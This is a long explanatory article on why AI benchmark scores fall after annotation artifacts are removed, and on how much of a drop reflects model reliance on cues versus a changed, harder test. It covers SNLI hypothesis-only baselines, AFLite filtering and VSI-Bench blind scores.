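# When a benchmark is cleaned of artifacts and scores fall: model weakness or a changed test?

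## How benchmarks are cleaned, and why a lower score has two readings

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of test items with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Many benchmarks contain artifacts, which are patterns that predict the right answer but aren't part of the skill being tested. If the correct option in a multiple-choice test tends to be the longest, a model can do well by picking long options. Researchers who find such a pattern often delete the items that contain it and score the same models again on the rest, and the scores usually fall. Some researchers take the drop as proof that the models were weaker than they had seemed. Others respond that the remaining items form a different test, often a harder one. Both explanations can be true of the same benchmark, and we can't tell from the two scores alone how much of the drop is due to each.

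### The SNLI experiment

The case that set the pattern comes from natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" conflicts with it (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) holds about 570,000 such pairs. Its makers took the premises from photo captions and paid crowd workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for every premise.

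People who write many sentences like these fall into habits, which Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) catalogued in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. To contradict a caption, workers tended to use "nobody", "no" or "never", or to write that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write something that followed from the caption, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or cut words. They made neutral hypotheses longer by adding adjectives and purpose clauses. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. The example with the dogs comes from the workers' guidelines and probably primed them, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause.

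Somebody who knows these habits can guess the label without the premise. To measure how often, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs in a text, on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test items. Always choosing the most common label would have been right for 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later corpus with more varied kinds of writing, the classifier was right for 53.9% of items, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

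They then called the test items that this classifier got right "easy" and the others "hard", and scored three of the strongest models of the time on each part. These models had trained in the ordinary way, with both sentences in view. Their accuracy on SNLI, in percent, was:

| Model | Full test set | Easy items | Hard items | Full minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 15.3 |
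| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 14.5 |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 13.8 |

On the MultiNLI test set whose genres match the training data, the same models' scores fell by 12.9 to 16.2 points. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts" and were worse at recognising entailment than people had believed, and that the task remained an open problem.

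Their paper also makes much of the case against reading the numbers that way. They observe that deleting every contradiction containing the word "no" leaves "no" mostly in neutral and entailed items, which creates a new artifact. The easy items also test real inferences that a model should be able to make, such as that a dog is an animal. The problem is the proportions of the sample, not any single easy item, so they thought it might be better to balance the telltale features across the labels than to delete anything.

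The gap did not go away with better models. Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, drew a small sample from each part of SNLI, 276 easy items and 285 hard ones. A version of the language model RoBERTa trained on the task scored 98.9% on the easy sample and 83.1% on the hard one. GPT-4o, without that training, scored 96.3% and 85.6%.

### Artifacts in the data, reliance in the model

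An artifact is a property of a data set, and a cue is the concrete feature that carries it, such as the word "no" or an answer option of unusual length. Language models can introduce artifacts, as careless crowd workers do. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. A classifier that read only the hypotheses labeled 86 to 96% of the models' hypotheses correctly, against 72% of the human-written ones in SNLI. In the training set GPT-4 generated, the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times, mostly to contradict a caption about something else.

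Researchers disagree about which correlations count as artifacts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a real test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the answer, so every label should be equally likely given any one word. By that standard even the word "amazing" in a film review is an artifact, because a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a damning review. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers this too sweeping. If pizza happens to get praise in a set of reviews and sushi happens to get complaints, "pizza" and "amazing" both go with a good review. Replacing pizza with another dish usually leaves the review good, but changing the adjective can make it bad. For Eisenstein, the artifacts to remove are features like "pizza", which predict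 the label although the label does not depend on them. Word counts alone cannot identify these artifacts, because someone must also judge which features ought to matter.

Reliance, by contrast, is a property of a model. A model relies on a cue if changing the cue but not the content would change its answer. Researchers test for reliance with items edited to change the cue or the right answer while leaving the rest as it was. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two such tests. In an invariance test, the edit doesn't change the right answer, so a sound model should give the same answer as before. In a sensitivity test, a minimal edit changes the right answer, and the model's answer should change to match.

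The presence of an artifact in a benchmark does not mean that a model relies on it. A model that understood both sentences perfectly would get all the easy SNLI items right, and so would a model that had only learned to look for "nobody". Researchers call the fastText classifier a partial-input baseline because it sees only part of each item, here the hypothesis without the premise. Its 67% score shows that the hypotheses contain usable cues, but it is not evidence about what a model does when it also has the premise.

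For benchmarks with pictures or video, a model's accuracy without the visuals is its blind score. This score can reflect both knowledge of the world and patterns in the benchmark's answers. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, report that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of expert-knowledge questions with images, without seeing the images. To find out why, they trained a text-only model on part of a benchmark's own questions and tested it on the rest. On MMMU the training didn't raise its score, so blind success there comes mostly from what models already know about the world. On VSI-Bench, a set of questions about space and objects in videos, the same training added 17.9 points because the answers follow patterns; for example, more than half of the counting questions have the answer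 "2".

The second reading of a lower score depends on the idea of a distribution shift, which is any change between two sets of data in the mix of items or in how features relate to answers. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) use the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, with an accuracy of 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. Part of the difference comes from the second hospital having different patients, with the link between record and outcome held fixed, and the rest comes from a change in that link. Cleaning a benchmark by deletion is a deliberate distribution shift. Each remaining item keeps its text and answer, but the mix of items changes, and so does the link between single features and answers, which the cleaning was meant to break.

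### Four ways of cleaning

The most transparent way to clean a benchmark is to name the cues in advance and delete the items in which they are strongest. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In the version used, each question has one true answer and one false one. A simple classifier using six features of the answer text, mainly related to negation, hedging and length, told true from false 68.9% of the time without seeing the question. The procedure deletes the pair that most reinforces the pattern, refits the classifier, and repeats until the classifier does little better than guess. It then restores every pair it can while keeping the classifier near chance. This leaves 476 of the 790 pairs and lowers the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. Anyone can see which pairs were deleted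 and why, but cues that nobody thought of remain, and some of the deleted pairs were fair questions, since "no" is often the proper reply to a misconception.

One way to clean a benchmark is to drop the items that a partial-input model solves, which doesn't require identifying the cue. The SNLI split was made this way, and the method has become common for benchmarks with images. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) pooled 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, gave five models the text without the picture, with eight tries per item, and dropped the items that the models got right more than half the time (80% for yes/no questions). This removed 9,465 items, or 40.7%. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar filter for benchmarks drawn from a pool of 43, with the threshold at an average blind score of two thirds. Such filters remove items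 whose wording gives the answer away, but they also remove items that a well-informed model can answer from general knowledge.

Adversarial filtering removes items that a chosen model, the filter model, predicts easily. The best-known version, AFLite, runs many simple classifiers on numerical representations of the items and repeatedly discards the items they predict most reliably. Brown and colleagues point out that these classifiers usually see the whole item, so an item may be removed because it carries a cue or because it is just easy. Namjoo and colleagues used AFLite on the answer texts alone to cut TruthfulQA to the same 476 pairs. The six-feature classifier still got 58.1% of the remaining pairs right, which suggests that many of the deletions had little to do with those six features. Some recent benchmarks use a panel of filter models and drop candidate questions that at least a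 set number of the models answer correctly (Li, 2026, *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*).

The fourth method, rewriting, keeps the item and changes its text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, checks each candidate question without its image and removes or rewrites it if the wording, common knowledge or the surrounding text gives the answer away. A rewritten item can keep its topic and difficulty, and researchers can compare a model's answers before and after the change. But someone has to verify the answer to the new text again, as Namjoo and colleagues note.

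### The arithmetic of a drop

For the methods that delete items, a short calculation shows where a lower score comes from. Call the items that survive the cleaned subset, and call the model's accuracy on the full benchmark minus its accuracy on the cleaned subset the drop. Let *w* be the share of items that the cleaning removes, *R* the model's accuracy on the removed items and *K* its accuracy on the kept ones. Accuracy on the full benchmark is the weighted average of the two:

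full accuracy = *w* × *R* + (1 − *w*) × *K*

Subtract *K* from both sides and the right-hand side collapses:

drop = *w* × (*R* − *K*)

The drop equals the share of items removed times the difference between accuracy on the removed items and accuracy on the kept items. This holds exactly for any score that is an average over items. Li uses the same weighted average to relate one model's lead over another on a benchmark to its lead on the wider population. On SNLI, the classifier solved 67% of the items, and the Densely Interactive Inference Network scored 93.4% on those and 72.7% on the rest. This gives a drop of 0.67 × 20.7 = 13.9 points, which matches the 13.8 in the table up to rounding.

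The formula does not depend on whether models used cues. If the deleted items are chosen at random, *R* and *K* will be about equal and the drop will be about zero. If they are items that models tend to get right, for whatever reason, *R* exceeds *K* and the score must fall. Yuan and colleagues openly deleted such items after their text-only filter. They removed 4,954 more items because a dozen models, now shown the pictures, averaged above 90% on them, and then 1,569 that reviewers had found defective. Average scores ended 20.3% lower. In their view, this indicates that the old pool obscured "true model performance", and that may explain some of the drop. But deleting items that nearly every model could already solve would have lowered the average even if no model had ever used a cue.

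To separate the possibilities one needs two more quantities. Suppose somebody edits the items so that the cue no longer points to any answer, and leaves the content alone. Let *R₀* be the model's accuracy on the removed items after this edit, and *K₀* its accuracy on the kept items after the same edit. Then, since the added terms cancel,

*R* − *K* = (*R* − *R₀*) + (*K₀* − *K*) + (*R₀* − *K₀*)

*R* − *R₀* is what the model loses on the removed items once the cue stops helping, and *K₀* − *K* is what it loses on the kept items because some of their cues mislead it. Their sum multiplied by *w* is the artifact effect, the part of the drop that comes from the model's reliance on cues. The rest of the drop, *w* × (*R₀* − *K₀*), is the selection effect, which comes from other differences between the removed and kept items, such as difficulty, topic or errors in the answer key.

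Misleading cues are easy to overlook, but SNLI's hard items should contain many of them, because these are by definition the items that the hypothesis-only classifier labeled wrongly. In an example from *HypoNLI* (2020), the premise describes a bare-chested man squeezing through a toilet seat ring, and the hypothesis describes a gentleman "with no chest hair" wrangling his way through a toilet seat. The correct label is entailment, but the word "no" goes with contradiction 82.7% of the time in this corpus, so a model that relies on the word gets the item wrong. Ignatev and colleagues found slight evidence of such cues when they replaced every premise with "Something is happening". RoBERTa then got 51.4% of the easy sample right but only 28.1% of the hard one. Blind guessing would get 33.3%, though on 285 items luck could just about explain the shortfall.

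A made-up example shows how much the split can matter. A filter removes 600 of a benchmark's 1,000 items. Models A and B each score 90% on the removed items and 60% on the kept ones. For simplicity, the kept items have no misleading cues, so *K₀* equals *K*.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 78% | 78% |
| Cleaned subset | 60% | 60% |
| Drop | 18 points | 18 points |
| Removed items, cue neutralised | 85% | 60% |
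| Artifact effect | 3 points | 18 points |
| Selection effect | 15 points | 0 points |

Neutralising the cue lowers model A's score on the removed items by only 5 points, which accounts for 3 points of its overall drop (0.6 × 5). The other 15 points arise because the removed items were easier for A even without the cue. Model B loses 30 points on the same items, which accounts for its whole 18-point drop (0.6 × 30). So the claim that the benchmark overstated the model's ability is right about B and mostly wrong about A, but anyone who saw only the scores of 78 and 60 could not tell the two models apart. If the cue were neutralised and all 1,000 items kept, B would score 60%, the same as on the cleaned subset, and A would score 75%. The cleaned score therefore underestimates A's performance across the original range of questions by 15 points, while the uncleaned score overestimates it by only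 3.

Misleading cues can make the artifact effect larger than the drop. Suppose B scores 60% on the kept items but would score 65% if their cues were neutralised. The artifact effect is then 0.6 × (30 + 5), or 21 points, and the selection effect is minus 3 points. Cues aside, the kept items are slightly easier than the removed ones, so the 18-point drop understates how much B's score depends on the cues.

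In published cases, the two effects are usually mixed. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench using hand-written rules that targeted predictable answers, and the score of a model trained on similar questions fell from 57.1 to 48.7. By the identity, it must have scored about 64 on the removed questions. Its score without visual input fell further, from 44.7 to 32.0, so the rules did remove questions that a model can answer blind. But they also removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones, which changed the content of the test. Brown and colleagues therefore released the result as a separate test and advise against replacing the original with it.

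For SNLI, the 2018 experiment provides *w*, *R* and *K* for three models, but not *R₀* or *K₀*. At least one result suggests that the hard items differ from the easy ones in more than the cues that defined the split. Ignatev and colleagues also ran a crude baseline that ranks hypotheses by how many word sequences they share with the premise. It scored 44.6% on the hard sample and 39.1% on the easy one. Shared wording seems to be a slightly better guide to the answer among the items left after the cleaning, so it may be a new cue in a set that was supposed to have fewer.

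## The view that the drop reveals a real weakness

The argument for trusting the lower score is that a real skill should not depend on giveaway words. Someone who can tell whether one sentence follows from another can do so whether or not the second sentence contains the word "nobody". A model with that skill should lose very few points when the items with giveaway words are deleted. The best of the 2018 models lost almost 14 points on SNLI when only the hard items counted, so on this view a good part of its original score came from something other than that skill.

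In the notation of the previous section, *R* and *K* should be about equal for a competent model, but only if the removed items were no easier than the kept ones apart from the cues. Most of the evidence for this view is meant to make that premise plausible. Researchers have measured how well people do on the remaining items. They have also trained models without the removed items and tested them elsewhere, and for benchmarks with images or video they have compared how far a model's score drops with and without the visuals.

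### Cues in six data sets out of ten

The evidence for this argument extends beyond SNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) checked ten data sets for the same task. They trained InferSent, a neural network that normally reads both sentences, on the hypotheses alone. On six of the ten, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The margin was widest on SNLI, at 69.0% against 34.3%. On SPR, a data set about the properties of the people and things in a sentence, the network scored 86.6%, higher than the best previously published result (80.6%).

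The network succeeded for different reasons in different data sets. In SNLI, single words often predicted the label, and all 52 counted occurrences of "Nobody" came from contradictions. Each FN+ hypothesis replaces one word of a sentence with a supposed paraphrase. Bad replacements often broke the grammar, so an ungrammatical hypothesis was probably not entailed. In SPR, the network seems to have used ordinary knowledge. A person can accept "Experts were sentient" and reject "The campaign was sentient" without reading the premise.

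Poliak and colleagues concede that using such knowledge is "not strictly wrong", although they think an interesting inference problem should require both sentences. So even this early evidence mixes the habits of people who write test items with facts that any competent reader knows, and only the habits clearly inflate scores. On the other four data sets, the network did no better than always guessing the most common label, which suggests that such cues are widespread but avoidable.

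### How AFLite chooses what to remove

A hypothesis-only model can find cues only where researchers thought to look, in the hypothesis. AFLite, the adversarial filter mentioned in the previous section, was an attempt to find cues without guessing where they are. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for a test of common sense based on the Winograd Schema Challenge. A typical problem reads "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the model has to decide what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Experts had written the 273 original problems so that word associations would not solve them, yet by 2019 language models were scoring around 90% on a variant of the test.

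Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models had found patterns in the problems. They paid crowd workers to write 77,000 new ones, kept the 53,000 that other workers found clear and not solvable by simple word association, and filtered those as follows:

1. They used 6,000 problems to train the language model RoBERTa on the task, then discarded those problems. The trained model converted each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings stay fixed from here on, which makes the procedure cheap.
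2. They split the problems at random 64 times. Each time they trained a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of 10,000 problems and let it predict the answers to the rest.
3. They gave each problem a predictability score, the share of correct predictions among the classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. They deleted the 500 problems with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75.
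5. They went back to step 2 with the remaining problems, and stopped when a round turned up fewer than 500 to delete.

Filtering left 12,282 problems. RoBERTa answered 79.1% of the filtered test problems correctly, and the majority vote of three crowd workers was right on 94.0%. Sakaguchi and colleagues concluded that the field was probably overestimating machine common sense, with models getting problems right for the wrong reasons. But the 90% and the 79.1% come from different problems by different writers, so the difference between them isn't a drop in the sense used here.

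One of the deleted problems complicates the conclusion. In it, a monkey enjoyed some balls and ignored some blocks "because he found them exciting", and the model has to decide which toys were exciting. A classifier can solve it by matching the positive word "exciting" to the toys the monkey enjoyed. A person who understands the sentence makes much the same connection, so this could be an artifact or just an easy piece of common sense.

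RoBERTa did no better than chance on the filtered test when it had trained only on the 9,248 filtered training problems. When it trained instead on about 10,000 problems drawn at random from the whole collection, most of which the filter would have deleted, it scored 74.7% on the same test. It must have learned something from the deleted problems that carries over to the kept ones, which would not happen if the deleted problems offered only giveaways.

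### From a procedure to a general claim

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, gave AFLite a mathematical footing and applied it to established benchmarks. Take a set of items *S* and a fixed representation of them. Train a classifier on a random part of *S*, test it on the rest, and average its accuracy over all such splits. They call the result the representation bias of *S*. If *p(i)* is the probability that a classifier trained without item *i* predicts its label correctly, then for splits of a fixed size

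bias of *S* = average of *p(i)* over the items in *S*

The ideal filter would find the subset of at least *n* items with the lowest bias, but the number of possible subsets grows exponentially, which makes it infeasible to search them all. Since the bias is an average of item scores, deleting the highest-scoring items is a sensible approximation. The scores need recalculating after each round because every deletion changes the classifiers' training data.

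This definition does not distinguish a cue from an easy item, so Le Bras and colleagues also ran the filter on artificial datasets in which they had planted a cue. They arranged points of two colours in concentric circles, which a straight line cannot separate, and gave 75% of the points extra features that reveal the colour to a linear classifier. On one of these datasets, filtering lowered the linear classifier's accuracy from 74% to 52%, close to guessing. The accuracy of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell from 90% to 83%.

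This example illustrates the argument, since the classifier with the right ability kept most of its score, while the one that depended on the cue fell nearly to chance. But a classifier that has the skill can still show a moderate drop. The capable one fell 13 points, from 84% to 71%, when the circles lay closest together.

### SNLI after filtering

Le Bras and colleagues then filtered SNLI, using embeddings from RoBERTa, and cut its training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. They trained each model again on the filtered items and tested it on items filtered in the same way. To see how much a smaller training set matters by itself, they also trained the models on 92,000 items chosen at random. Accuracy, in percent, was:

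| | Full SNLI | Random training set of the same size | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| BERT, an earlier language model | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa was more accurate than people on the full data but 15 points less accurate than people on the filtered data. This side of the debate quotes this kind of result most often, and the comparison with people makes it persuasive. If the filter had simply kept the hard items, human accuracy should have fallen about as much as the models' did. It fell 10.3 points, while RoBERTa's fell 30, and the smaller training set accounts for only about 4 of those 30.

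Scores fell similarly on other benchmarks. RoBERTa dropped from 90.3% to 66.2% on MultiNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. On ImageNet, the standard test of naming what is in a photograph, the best image classifier dropped from 84.4% to 63.5%. RoBERTa also lost 13.7 points on SNLI when the filter used embeddings from a much weaker model, so the effect doesn't depend on filtering the data with RoBERTa's own embeddings.

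Still, human accuracy also fell by 10 points, which is a sizable drop. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filtered set is somewhat harder for everyone and that filtering may remove "genuinely easy examples". They suggest that future filters should try to keep human accuracy unchanged. If the human drop were a fair measure of the added difficulty, about a third of RoBERTa's drop would be a selection effect. It is only a rough measure, because an item can be harder for a model than for a person even when no cue is involved.

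This experiment also differs from the one in the previous section, where Gururangan and colleagues scored the same trained models on fewer items. Here the filter changed the training data as well, so the scores of 92.6% and 62.6% come from two RoBERTa models trained on different data. The identity drop = *w* × (*R* − *K*) therefore doesn't apply, and the 30-point drop includes whatever the second model failed to learn because the filter had removed the examples that would have taught it.

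### Whether training without the removed items helps

Retraining does make another test possible. If the removed items mostly teach unreliable shortcuts, a model trained without them should do better on data where those shortcuts fail. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed this way. Each hypothesis reuses words from its premise, which can lead a model to answer that the hypothesis follows from the premise. Le Bras and colleagues scored only the pairs where it does not. They compared three versions of RoBERTa: one trained on all 550,000 SNLI items, one on 182,000 items that a milder version of the filter had kept, and one on 182,000 random items.

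On pairs that merely share words, the model trained on the filtered set scored 94.1%, the one trained on the full set 88.4%, and the one trained on the random set 56.6%. On pairs where the hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise, they scored 46.3%, 28.2% and 19.6%. A model trained on a third of the data beat one trained on all of it, which is hard to explain if the filter only selected difficult items at the expense of useful ones. Results were similar on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of items written to fool models. After further training on that data, the model that had started from filtered SNLI scored 65.1% in the first of three rounds, and the one that had started from full SNLI scored 58.5%. In the other two rounds, the filtered-SNLI model led by 0.8 and 2.7 points.

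The benefit was uneven. On the remaining language tests, the filtered and full training sets gave similar results, with the full set slightly ahead on some. The image results support the view even less. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, the best model scored 10.4% after filtered training and 8.5% after training on a random set of the same size, but 20.6% after training on everything, so the removed images were useful there. Hard examples may also teach a model more than easy ones even when no cue is involved. If so, better transfer would not show that the removed items contained artifacts. HANS is the most persuasive of these tests because it targets a particular habit, and that habit weakened after filtered training.

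### Answering without the video

Benchmarks with images or video allow a more direct check, since a researcher can withhold the image or video. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) write in *Mirage Probes* that models often answer questions about an image correctly when they aren't given the image, which raises their scores "without reflecting visual grounding".

Brown and colleagues built the most developed version of the argument around such blind answers. For the text-only training described in the previous section, they divide a benchmark's questions into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every question has been scored. A question's bias score is the probability the model assigns to the right option if the question is multiple-choice, or the accuracy of the model's estimate if it is numerical. Subtracting the score the same model gets without this training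 shows how much of the result comes from patterns in the test itself.

Besides the gain of 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, the training added 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which tests counting, depth and spatial relations in still images. Brown and colleagues deliberately kept the CV-Bench figure cautious. The untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of the required option letter, and they gave those answers the credit of a random guess. Marking them wrong would have made the gain about 18.4 points. They also checked whether the VSI-Bench gain came from questions about the same scene appearing on both sides of a split. When they kept each scene in one part, the gain was still 17.0 points.

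They use these scores to clean the benchmark with a procedure they call Iterative Bias Pruning. It removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, refits the text-only predictor on the rest, recalculates the scores, and repeats until it has removed a set number of questions or no high scores are left. It refits the predictor each time because deleting questions can create a new pattern, as with the word "no" in SNLI.

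Brown and colleagues made VSI-Bench-Debiased, the cleaned version they released, with the hand-written rules described in the previous section, not with this automatic procedure. The rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. They tested LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on the cleaned version before and after fine-tuning it on 10,000 questions they generated from VSI-Bench's templates, using other scenes. The table gives scores on the full benchmark and then on the cleaned one for both versions of the model and for three other models. The gap is the score with video minus the blind score.

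| Model | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | 57.1 → 48.7 | 44.7 → 32.0 | 12.4 → 16.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, before fine-tuning | 37.0 → 31.9 | 25.9 → 20.2 | 11.2 → 11.6 |
| Cambrian-S | 66.1 → 58.3 | 46.9 → 32.3 | 19.2 → 26.0 |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6 → 41.5 | 32.5 → 28.2 | 11.1 → 13.2 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 45.3 → 38.4 | 32.5 → 25.1 | 12.8 → 13.3 |

### Why the gap says more than the drop

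The fine-tuned model lost 8.4 points with video, but it would have lost points on any set of harder questions. The gap between its scores with video and blind is more informative because general difficulty should lower both. The gap widens only if video helped less on the removed questions than on the kept ones. By the weighted average from the previous section, video added about 9 points to the fine-tuned model's score on the removed questions and 16.7 on the kept ones. When Brown and colleagues deleted 54% of the questions at random, the gap stayed at 12.4 points on average. They treat the fall in the blind score as the primary sign that the cleaning worked and the wider gap as a secondary one.

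The other models' results show that the drop alone can be misleading. InternVL2.5-26B lost 6.9 points with video, nearly as many as the fine-tuned model, but its gap hardly changed. InternVL3-9B lost only 2.1 points, but its gap grew by about the same amount. The gap grew most for Cambrian-S and the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video, which had the highest blind scores at the start.

A wider gap shows that the cleaned test depends more on the video, but it does not by itself show that a model was weaker than its score suggested. A model that watched every video perfectly and answered every question correctly would never have needed a cue, yet deleting the questions it could also have answered blind would lower its blind score and widen its gap. To show weakness, one also has to look at how the score with video changed, and the comparison with the model before fine-tuning is useful for this.

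That earlier version had not trained on questions from VSI-Bench's templates, yet it still lost 5.1 points with video and 5.7 without. It may have already used general knowledge, such as the usual size of household objects, on many of the removed questions. Those questions may also have been easier in some ordinary way, or of types where guessing succeeds more often. Either explanation would lower both scores by similar amounts and leave the gap between them about the same, so we can't tell from these figures which is right. If we assume that harder questions would lower any model's score with video by 5.1 points, about 3 points of the fine-tuned model's 8.4-point loss can be attributed to what it learned in fine-tuning. This estimate is crude because a model with a higher score has more to lose and the earlier version may have used cues too.

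The effect of the fine-tuning is better evidence. On the full benchmark, it raised the score by 20.1 points with video and by 18.8 points without it. The first number alone would therefore greatly overstate how much the model improved at judging space in videos. On the removed questions, fine-tuning added about 23 points with video and about 25 without it. On the kept questions, it added 17 with video and 12 without it. So the training did teach the model something about using video, and the cleaned test shows this more clearly than the full benchmark, but the removed questions show no sign of it.

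This is stronger evidence than a hypothesis-only classifier can provide, because the same model answers both with and without the video. The model might still not use what it learned about typical answers when the video is available, but then it would be a strange coincidence that the gains are so similar.

The automatic procedure gave weaker results than the hand-written rules. Removing a fifth of the questions didn't change the fine-tuned model's gap. Removing 54%, separately for each type of question, raised it to between 14.1 and 14.7, compared with 16.7 under the hand-written rules. Which questions are removed also depends heavily on the predictor. Brown and colleagues built a second predictor, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that uses hand-made features of each question. Of the 200 questions that the language model picked for removal, the forest picked only 68, although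 it was allowed to pick 1,000. Brown and colleagues conclude that "there is no single correct pruned set". The cleaned score is therefore a correction only in a loose sense, since another reasonable cleaning would have given a different score.

### What counts as a shortcut

Whether the earlier version of LLaVA-Video had a weakness or just some useful knowledge depends on what counts as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues consider any way of answering without the visuals a problem, whether the model learned it from the benchmark's patterns or already knew it, because it defeats the stated purpose of a vision benchmark.

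On Brown and colleagues' definition, the original VSI-Bench score was inflated as a measure of seeing, even if every answer behind it was reasonable. The benchmark asks for the longest dimension of an object in centimetres, and its dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. A random forest given no video scores 61.4% on the size questions, against 29.9% for guessing from common answers, almost entirely by giving each kind of object its typical size. Manufacturers make dishwashers to a near-standard size, so a person who answered "about 90" without looking would be showing sound knowledge of kitchens. Brown and colleagues would still remove such questions or find objects whose sizes vary more, like the benchmark's ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm.

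## The view that the drop reflects a changed test

A cleaned subset is not a random sample of the original benchmark, and the way its items were chosen can by itself lower scores. A model that uses no cues has an artifact effect of zero, but it still loses points if the removed items were the ones it found easier.

Bowman and Dahl mention the extreme case in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). Any model that makes mistakes could be tested on only the examples it gets wrong. A model with 99% accuracy would then fall to zero, even if it had never used spurious cues.

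Deleting items also doesn't change any of the model's answers. When researchers score the same trained model on fewer items, it makes no new mistakes, and its score falls because many of its correct answers are no longer counted. So the lower score is evidence of a hidden weakness only if someone shows that the model relied on cues to get those answers.

### Eighteen filter models, four tests

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines how much the choice of filter matters. Its experiments cover SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Phang and colleagues adapted AFLite, the filter described in the previous section, to act on the evaluation items separately. The simple classifiers learn only from training items. In each round they predict the evaluation items,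 and the filter removes any that they predict reliably enough, with no limit on the number removed per round.

The models had trained on the ordinary, unfiltered training data, so poorer training can't explain any of the drop, unlike in the SNLI experiment by Le Bras and colleagues. The identity drop = *w* × (*R* − *K*) therefore applies.

Phang and colleagues used each of 18 language models as the filter model, then scored all 18 on every filtered set. The weakest scored 60.2% on the full MultiNLI test and the strongest, a large version of DeBERTa, scored 90.8%. On all four tests, stronger filter models generally led to lower scores for all the models. Most models had scored between 80 and 90% on MultiNLI, but after filtering with the strongest DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores held up better on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed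 far above chance. Phang and colleagues suspect this is because the models were further from solving those two tests, which made it harder for the classifiers to pick out the easy items.

The filtered MultiNLI test must be an unusual sample of the full test. The strongest DeBERTa got 9.2% of the full test wrong. If it scored at most 45% on the kept items, then at least 55% of them were among those mistakes, so the kept items can be at most about a sixth of the original test.

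Someone who trusts the lower score could reply that scores keep falling because a stronger filter model finds more cues. These results can't rule that out, because nobody edited the cues to see which answers would change. But Phang and colleagues point out that if the classifiers inside the filter were as capable as the models under test, the filter would remove every item those models can solve, whether through the intended skill or through cues, and leave every model at chance. The size of the drop would then depend more on the filter model than on the models being tested.

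One result from Phang and colleagues better fits the view that the drop reflects model weakness. As the filter models got stronger, the weakest models did slightly better on three of the four tests. Phang and colleagues suggest that a weak filter may keep items that contradict simple rules of thumb, and that weak models follow those rules and so get the items wrong more often than if they guessed. If so, some of the drop under weak filters came from models relying on artifacts.

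The kept items also differed in how much annotators agreed on them, which has nothing to do with cues. Five people had labelled each evaluation item in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the stronger the filter model, the less they agreed on the items it kept. Agreement on the items removed in the first round was high whichever model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the kept items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. In any of these cases, a model can lose points by giving an answer that some of the annotators also gave.

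### Rankings near chance

If filtering only made a test harder, the better models should stay ahead. Phang and colleagues found that the ranking depended on which model did the filtering. Strong filter models scrambled the ranking on SNLI and MultiNLI. On the other two tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied. When the filter used the same base model as the models being tested, nearly all of those models fell several places and none rose.

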